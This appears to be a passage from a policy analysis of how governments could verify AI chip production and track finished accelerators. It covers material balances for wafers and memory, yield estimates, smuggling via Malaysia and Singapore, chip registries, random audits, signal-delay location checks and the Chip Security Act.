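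The foundry reports would not give Johari what he needs, even if BIS shared them. They show what a foundry sold to a designer, not who imported the finished chips, and they leave out Nvidia. BIS would have to draw on licence applications and export filings instead. American export law keeps this information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it when that is in the national interest. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, had already urged the Commerce Department to share information that would help Malaysian officials identify the owners of the country's new data centres.

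China gains nothing from the arrangement. Chinese designers cannot be approved or authorised, because BIS believes they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. The US government also learns very little from the reports about China's own production, since SMIC and Huawei have no reason to report to BIS.

Beijing would therefore have little reason to accept the present rule as a model for joint monitoring, and Malaysia might hesitate too. On the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would not agree to conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and producing chips there.

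BIS also has limited means of checking the reports it receives. It can compare a foundry's report with the designer's own accounts or with export filings, but American inspectors cannot enter a fab in Taiwan and count wafers without Taiwan's consent. Taiwanese officials could make that check much more easily if they had the reported figures.

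## Checking declared output against machines, wafers and memory

A foundry could leave some accelerators out of its production report, and the government receiving it might never notice. But a factory can't make an accelerator without using up wafers, memory and time on particular machines, and it buys most of these from companies that keep their own records. An outsider can estimate output from those inputs and compare the estimate with the declaration.

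Such checks would matter most for China, because outsiders' estimates of Chinese output differ so widely. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Huawei puts two dies in each of its current accelerators, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is 1.5 million accelerators. Nobody outside China can currently tell whether Huawei raised its plans after Bloomberg's report, or whether the 1.6 million leaves out dies it already had in stock.

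### The material balance

Whatever a factory held at the start of a period, plus what it received, should equal what it sent out or scrapped plus what it has left. Any difference is a gap that somebody has to explain:

gap = opening stock + received − sent out − scrapped − closing stock

Suppose a fab starts the year with 10,000 blank wafers, buys 52,000, prints 50,000, breaks 1,500 and ends the year with 10,300 (invented figures). It should have 10,500 left, so 200 are unaccounted for. That could be a counting mistake, but under the assumptions of the worked example below, 200 wafers are enough for about 4,000 accelerators.

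Tax inspectors use similar reasoning when they compare a pizzeria's declared sales with the flour it bought. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also likens audits of the chip supply chain to tax audits.

| Stage | What comes in | What goes out | Conversion to the next stage | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | New and second-hand machines | Machines sold or scrapped | Wafers each machine can print | ASML, Nikon, other toolmakers |
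| Wafers | Blank wafers | Finished and broken wafers | Dies per wafer | Wafer makers such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco |
| Dies | Dies cut from finished wafers | Working dies and rejects | Dies per accelerator | Usually nobody |
| Memory | Stacks bought or made at home | Stacks used, resold or wasted | Stacks per accelerator | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, for their own stacks |
| Packages | Dies and memory stacks | Working accelerators and failures | None | The testing company, if it is a separate firm |

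Within each row, an inspector compares quantities of the same kind. Moving from one row to the next requires a conversion, such as the number of wafers a machine can print, and most of the uncertainty comes from these conversions.

Unsold chips are easy to overlook when estimating output. Nvidia reportedly had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It had also written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model for the Chinese market, after the US government restricted their sale. All these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging, but an estimate based on Nvidia's sales would have missed them.

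Timing can also create false gaps between declared output and the wafers and memory used to check it. Epoch AI assumes that a fab finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that the memory goes in about eight weeks before. When production is growing fast, a quarter's wafers will therefore seem too many for the chips sold that quarter.

### From machines to wafers

The number of wafers a fab can process depends on its slowest group of machines, which in advanced fabs is often lithography:

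wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours in the month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of hours the machine spends printing. A wafer can need more exposures than it has layers, because fabs without EUV use several exposures to print a single fine layer.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a speed of 295 wafers an hour for one of ASML's recent immersion DUV machines, and up to 34 patterning steps for a 7-nanometre chip made with DUV. If the machine runs for 80 per cent of a 720-hour month:

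295 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 34 ≈ 5,000 wafers a month

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. On these figures SMIC would need only 12 machines. It surely uses more, since its machines are probably older and slower. But ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025 alone, and a dozen or two would be hard to pick out among the many that make older chips. A count of DUV machines therefore sets only a loose upper limit on China's advanced output.

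Machines can also run much slower than their ratings. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen estimates the speed of EUV machines from the memory maker SK hynix's orders. Five machines could print five layers on 100,000 wafers a month if each processed 174 wafers an hour with 80 per cent uptime. SK hynix ordered around 20, from which Chen infers an effective speed well below 100 wafers an hour. ASML quotes 220 for its latest standard model. SK hynix may have ordered ahead for fabs it has yet to fill, but if Chen is right, an inspector who relied on the advertised speed would overestimate capacity by a factor of two or more.

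ASML could correct much of this error using its sales and service records. Its finance chief, Dassen, said that higher machine use by certain customers was one reason its service income grew in 2025.

Published figures are a poor substitute for those records. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* records that EUV sales rose 39 per cent in 2025, partly because each machine cost more. ASML sold 327 lithography machines that year, 27 of them used. Tom's Hardware writes that 33 per cent of the units went to China, which would be about 108, but Caixin Global gives the same 33 per cent as a share of sales by value. China can't buy EUV machines, the most expensive kind, so its share of units should be higher than its share of value, and the true number is probably well above 108. ASML could confirm the number from its order book.

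Japanese suppliers could provide a second check. Fabs usually link each lithography machine to a resist-coating machine, in most cases from Tokyo Electron, so Tokyo Electron's count of machines at a given fab should roughly match ASML's. Each exposure needs fresh resist, so a resist maker's deliveries indicate how much printing a fab did rather than how much it could have done. Sumco and Shin-Etsu know how many blank wafers they delivered. These checks would not cover what Chinese fabs buy from Chinese suppliers.

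### From wafers to working dies

The number of dies on a wafer is a matter of geometry. AnySilicon, a chip-industry website, compares the problem to fitting square stickers on a round sheet. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Each processor die in Huawei's Ascend 950 measures about 400 square millimetres. For a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3 = 143.4, or 143 whole dies.

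Yield, the share of dies that work, is much harder to establish. The simplest model in EESemi's *Test Yield Models* assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−AD)

D is the number of defects per unit of area. A larger die is more likely to catch a defect, so its yield is lower. Many experts consider this model too pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster and leave other parts of the wafer clean. Murphy's model allows for some variation across the wafer:

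yield = [(1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD]²

For illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for one of Huawei's phone processors work. In the simple model, this implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies and 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Murphy's model, also a textbook formula, gives 38 and 17 per cent when fitted to the same phone processor, which raises the estimated output of the largest dies by more than a third.

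Even so, the formulas can expose some implausible claims. SemiAnalysis writes that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers would hold 2.9 million Ascend 950-sized dies, and about 1 million of them would work at a yield of 35 per cent. Even 2 million working dies would require a yield of 70 per cent, so the claim is either optimistic or refers to output per year.

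### A worked example

This example combines an invented declaration with published estimates. Suppose China declares that SMIC used 50,000 wafers in a year to make 1 million Ascend 950s. Suppose also that inspectors have confirmed the number of wafers, which is about 7 per cent of what SMIC's advanced lines could process in a year at 60,000 wafers a month. The packaging yield is assumed to be 80 per cent, as in Epoch AI's estimates for earlier Ascends.

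50,000 wafers × 143 dies = 7.15 million dies

7.15 million × 35% = 2.5 million working dies

2.5 million ÷ 2 × 80% = 1 million accelerators

The declared output is consistent with the number of wafers, but very different totals would be too, because the yield (the share of usable chips) is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five chips from SMIC met the targets of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Epoch AI gives a typical yield of 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes, though that range mainly reflects production at TSMC.

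| Actual yield | Basis | Accelerators from 50,000 wafers | Difference from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cambricon's reported yield | 572,000 | 428,000 fewer |
| 35% | Simple model, from the phone processor | 1,001,000 | Almost none |
| 50% | Bottom of the typical advanced range | 1,430,000 | 430,000 more |

If SMIC's true yield were 50 per cent and it declared 35 per cent, it could hide about 430,000 Ascend 950 accelerators while still accounting for every wafer. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that researchers use as a unit of measure, so the hidden chips would equal more than 200,000 H100s.

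A change of one percentage point in yield changes output by 28,600 accelerators, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s and to do much worse with smaller ones. So if the declared yield is slightly too low, the undeclared chips could supply one data centre near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, or several below it.

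A country might also want to overstate its output, for example if a treaty based future quotas on past production. The 20 per cent row shows that the wafer count would not reveal that either.

### Counting the scarcer inputs

Inspectors can narrow the range by counting inputs that go mainly into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value and 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of all TSMC's advanced wafers, the missing ones could supply a tenth of the four companies' accelerators, while the same share of the packaging would be enough for only about 1 per cent.

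EUV machines are less specific to AI, because the same machines print phone processors. Only ASML makes them, so they are easy to count, and their number limits how many advanced wafers TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make. Counting them does not help check output of the Ascend, which SMIC prints with DUV machines.

Checking the memory supply would help a great deal in the worked example. Suppose all the accelerators are a version of the Ascend 950 with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. One million working accelerators would need 5 million stacks rather than 4 million, because a fifth of the packages fail and waste their memory. The hidden 430,000 would need about 2.1 million more. If inspectors knew the memory supply to within 5 per cent, SMIC could hide only about 50,000 accelerators.

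Packaging yield also adds some uncertainty. If it were 90 per cent instead of 80, the same 5 million stacks would be enough for 125,000 more accelerators. The uncertainty is smaller at TSMC, where the older version of CoWoS has a yield of 95 to 99 per cent.

Samsung and SK hynix know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they sold, of which type, and to which buyer. Outsiders have to estimate the stockpile that Chinese companies built up before American restrictions on memory began in December 2024. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* repeats a SemiAnalysis estimate of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, while Epoch AI uses 13 million. The difference is enough for about 160,000 of Huawei's older accelerators, which need eight stacks each. Most of the stockpile is unsuitable for Huawei's newest Ascend accelerators, so a list of sales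 by type would help inspectors determine which models Huawei could have built.

But the Korean companies' records may trace memory only as far as a distributor. Some analysts suspect that two distributors of Samsung's memory have been passing it on to China. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusual rises in the distributors' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The distributors' delivery records would be much better evidence, if inspectors could get them.

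Huawei can also avoid the shortage by designing accelerators that use other memory. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 to use a slower kind, probably from the Chinese company CXMT, so a count of high-bandwidth memory would miss half of them. CXMT is also expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Korean sales records will therefore probably cover a shrinking share of China's supply.

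Equipment makers such as Japan's Disco, whose grinding machines thin memory wafers for stacking, would notice some of this expansion. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding stacked dies, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. The increase is a sign of growing investment in advanced packaging, but it does not show how many accelerators are being made.

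### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used the material balance for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls the gap between recorded and measured material "material unaccounted for". In a plant that processes plutonium in bulk, this gap is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. A gap alone does not prove theft, so inspectors ask whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

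The gap can be large even without any theft. In 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, or roughly 3 per cent of the total. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount needed for one bomb. Japanese officials attributed the shortfall mainly to losses in waste and to overestimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained.

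Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually, including rejected dies. If a fab kept its rejects until inspectors had counted them, the inspectors could account for every die on every wafer and would not have to estimate the yield. They would still need to test a sample, since a fab could label working dies as rejects. Some dies that fail a commercial test can also be used in slower products, as Tom's Hardware points out, and a military laboratory might want them.

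The analogy is weaker for detecting past production. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Plutonium changes over time in ways that allow chemists to date it, and the IAEA's samples indicated several operations over several years. A fab's past output leaves no such trace, and the evidence is mostly in computer records that the fab controls.

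There is also no chip equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. A gap that inspectors could safely ignore one year might matter a few years later.

### Inspecting the fabs

Inspectors inside a fab could replace many of these estimates with direct counts. Fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The paper proposes inspections, cameras, stock audits and employee interviews to check whether a fab has the capacity it declares and whether it makes or ships unauthorised chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests adding continuous monitoring to periodic visits.

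*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a fuller, hypothetical system, which it does not recommend. Fabs would report their chips and chipmaking machines, and inspectors would look for undeclared machines and check that the building matched its declared design. Instruments on the production line would collect data, and inspectors at the gates would monitor what went in and out.

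Monitoring at the gates has a precedent at Votkinsk, where from 1988 American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory checked vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Chips are much harder to intercept because a standard carrier box of 25 wafers is only about the size of a small suitcase. On the figures in the worked example, it holds enough working dies for 500 accelerators.

Interviews could be particularly useful for checking yield. Many engineers in a fab know roughly what share of dies work, and a government would have trouble getting all of them to repeat the same false figure. But yield is one of a fab's most closely guarded commercial secrets, so a joint system would have to restrict who learned it.

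*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using inspections to enforce a limit on the number of chips or to check that a fab makes only authorised designs. If an agreement closed a fab, satellite images and electricity use could show whether it stayed closed.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six would track chip production, but only three included inspections of the fabs. Without inspections, the tracking would depend heavily on what manufacturers chose to report.

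### Undeclared fabs and old chips

Inspections can't cover a fab that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If less capable chips became sufficient, a hidden fab would be more feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres that used its chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for new fabs being built and controlling the supply of machines and wafers.

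Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent covert chip production for years. This seems too optimistic for China, which already makes accelerators without EUV and is developing its own machines. Diverting wafers from a declared fab would also probably be easier than hiding a factory.

An estimate of Chinese chip output that covered only SMIC could miss a large part of the total, even though the fabs Huawei is building are visible from space. The Decoder reported that these plants could match or exceed SMIC's capacity within a year, and SemiAnalysis notes that export controls do not cover all of them.

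A material balance needs an opening stock, so monitors must also count the chips that already exist. Millions of accelerators were in use before anyone proposed to register them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect many universities and small companies.

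Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the chips whose owners are now unknown, but that around a million would remain untraced. Nuclear inspectors have reconstructed an opening stock before. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA worked through years of operating records from the country's uranium enrichment plants to check how much enriched uranium they had produced. South Africa cooperated fully, and it had far fewer sites to check than there are buildings containing AI chips.

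Errors in the opening count would gradually shrink as a share of the total as new chips are made. Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators Nvidia makes in 2026 alone will have the computing power of 23 million H100s. But older chips keep working after newer ones appear, and a hidden stock of them could become more useful as algorithms improve.

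## Following finished chips to their users

An exact count of the accelerators leaving the packaging plants would not show who is using them a year later. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

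### How many chips smugglers have moved

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the main allegations from 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total.

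In the larger case, involving Super Micro, the defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a pass-through company that could not have stored or used them all. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the servers got there.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

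Epoch AI then estimates how much smuggling nobody has noticed. The basic calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000 H100s. A detection rate of 80 per cent would give 176,000, and 10 per cent would give 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full model draws each uncertain number at random many times and gives a median estimate of about 530,000. The assumed detection rate affects the estimate most, and it rests partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

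Epoch AI also makes a separate estimate from sales on the Chinese black market. Every smuggled chip has to reach a buyer, so multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells should give a similar total. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100s through 2025. Combining both estimates gives Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

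The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | Computing power in H100s | 90% range in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
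| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the black market from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction. The order of magnitude, which the indictments support, is therefore much more trustworthy than the medians.

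### Routes through Malaysia and Singapore

Each sale between the server maker and the final user is a chance to divert an accelerator. Most of these sales happen outside the United States, where American police cannot easily intervene. Singapore has many of the trading companies and Malaysia has many of the data centres, so a large order from either country looks normal.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total. The shipments are good evidence that the route exists but little evidence of its size, since Kondi could count only those whose paperwork named the chips.

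National trade figures suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Selling these chips is legal in China, so a smuggler has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs than to Malaysian customs.

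Innocent trade through a third economy would also produce such a gap, for example if a company assembled servers in Penang and sold them to China through Singapore. Juniewicz's wording, "consistent with" smuggling, is about right. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, they would contain about 100,000 chips.

Malaysian customs has caught some shipments. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October it seized 30 more, worth $12.2 million, in the airport's free trade zone. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked both seizures to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. If each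 server held eight accelerators, a common design, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025 alone.

Singapore also charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines, which had gone on to Malaysia.

### What a chip registry would record

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). A chip registry would fill this gap by recording the history of each accelerator, much as a land registry does for a house.

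Keeping this history requires a reliable way to identify the chip. A printed serial number is easy to read but also easy to copy. A better identifier is a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. Nvidia has put such keys in its data-centre chips since the H100 so that customers can check that their chips are genuine.

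Each time the chip changed hands or moved to another building, somebody would file a record. It would need to contain:

- the chip's identity and model
- the old and new owners, and the companies that control them
- the address where the chip will run
- the date of the transfer and the number of any export licence
- the chip's condition, including whether somebody has scrapped it or sent it for repair.

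Accelerators fail, and owners replace them. If owners did not report the chips they scrapped, the registry would list more and more chips that no inspector could find, and a smuggler could explain a missing chip by saying it had broken.

Suppose a Singaporean reseller sells a rack of 72 accelerators to a data centre in Johor. If only the reseller has to report the sale, it can name a buyer that never receives the rack. If the data centre also has to confirm delivery, a missing confirmation reveals the problem within weeks. The two companies could still collude and file matching false records, so someone has to check some of the chips in person.

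CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends making one body, which could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. That body would keep the duty however many times the chip was sold. This seems wise, because a duty that passed to each new owner would eventually fall on the smuggler. Governments sharing a registry would also have to agree on who runs it, which is a harder political question.

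### How random checks work

Inspectors cannot visit every chip, but they don't need to. They can pick entries from the registry at random, travel to the recorded addresses at short notice, and ask each chip to identify itself. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips is missing and n are checked, the chance that every checked chip is where it should be is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5 per cent are missing, 59 checks give about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of discovering that at least one is missing.

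| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row is the alleged shortfall at Megaspeed, 50,000 chips out of 136,000. Seven random checks would probably have revealed it.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 59 is enough for 10,000 chips or 10 million. But Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, and 5 per cent of those would be about a million. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks. Random audits are therefore well suited to catching a dishonest reseller but much less suited to verifying a treaty that has to rule out one secret data centre.

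If honest mistakes leave 1 per cent of the registry's addresses out of date, 59 checks have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing from its registered address, even if nobody has smuggled anything. A missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate its owner, but would rarely be proof of a crime.

The checks must also be unpredictable. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could solve the problem by making the audits random.

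### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip connected to the internet can help show where it is. A trusted server at a known address, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

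Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes one millisecond must have come from within about 100 kilometres if the signal travelled through fibre. The strict limit is 150 kilometres, because light travels faster in empty space.

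Suppose a data centre in Johor is 40 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The fastest possible reply takes 0.4 milliseconds, but cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a real reply might take two milliseconds. That time shows only that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the landmark. This area includes parts of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, so Malaysian officials could use the check to rule out China, but not to determine whether the chip had left their country.

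For that purpose, the check can be very imprecise. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so if a chip's reply reached a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 18 milliseconds, the landmark could rule out that the chip was in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

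A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, broken or switched off, and some legitimate owners keep their machines off the internet for security. The check can therefore clear chips that reply quickly but only raise suspicion about the others. It also relies on the chip's key staying secret and on honest operators running the landmarks.

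A chip's location also does not show who is using it. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. This is a better reason to supplement location checks than to reject them, as the article does, because moving chips into China is still a large part of the problem.

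### How ready the technology is

CSET compared five kinds of check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal delay. It judged that only physical inspections and signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Its researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling patterns. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them.

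That result is strong, but it comes from a model, and no regulator has yet run such a system across millions of chips. CSET itself warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It expects the checks to provide leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. Somebody would still have to follow up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

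The industry's public position is more negative. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the idea, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this claim from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

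In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, which is much harder than serving honest customers because the tool would have to work even if the chips' owner tried to defeat it.

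### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks of this kind for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, sponsored it in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Legis1 gives the vote as 42 to 0.

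The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose signal-delay checks, but it could also accept on-site audits or, according to Newsroom America, statements from the companies themselves.

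This wording is looser than Huizenga's own amendment of August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), which required a mechanism that "permits location verification" and required licence holders to notify the government of certain problems. The newer wording fits CSET's advice to start flexibly. It would also let a cautious department satisfy the law with paperwork, which would add little to what exporters already declare.

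On 8 December 2026, House leaders included the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, alongside the MATCH Act and a third measure on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

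The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that adding location features would create new weaknesses for hackers to attack. Any software that answers messages from outside carries some risk. The risk is smaller if the chip only signs a number than if the owner or a government can control it remotely, so the level of risk depends largely on what the Commerce Department asks for.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it made for China, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese buyers will probably remain suspicious of any chip that reports to a server certified in Washington, even if it reveals only its distance from that server.

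### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. He said in an interview summarised by Fortune (2025) that US officials wanted to make sure servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

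The resulting permit rule of July 2025 is narrower than the American request because it covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. The transit provision matters most for smuggling. In the October 2026 case, the servers were in transit from one Asian country to another, and the missing permit gave Malaysian customs a legal reason to seize them.

The rule does not cover imports, so it gives Malaysia no list of the chips that arrive and stay. This helps explain why the present trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had to ask Washington for the names of importers in December 2026. An import register would be a natural next step, and would give the government its own record to compare with American export filings.

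### American conditions on sales to China

Since January 2026, a chip's presence in China has not in itself been a sign of smuggling. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and other chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS now considers each application for these chips separately.

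Several of the conditions give BIS information it did not have before. The exporter must report how many of the same chips, such as Nvidia's H200, it has shipped to customers in the United States, because sales to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen its customers.

Before each shipment goes to China, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips in the United States. The easier policy also applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese buyer. This is wasteful, but it means American customs sees the chip enter and leave the country.

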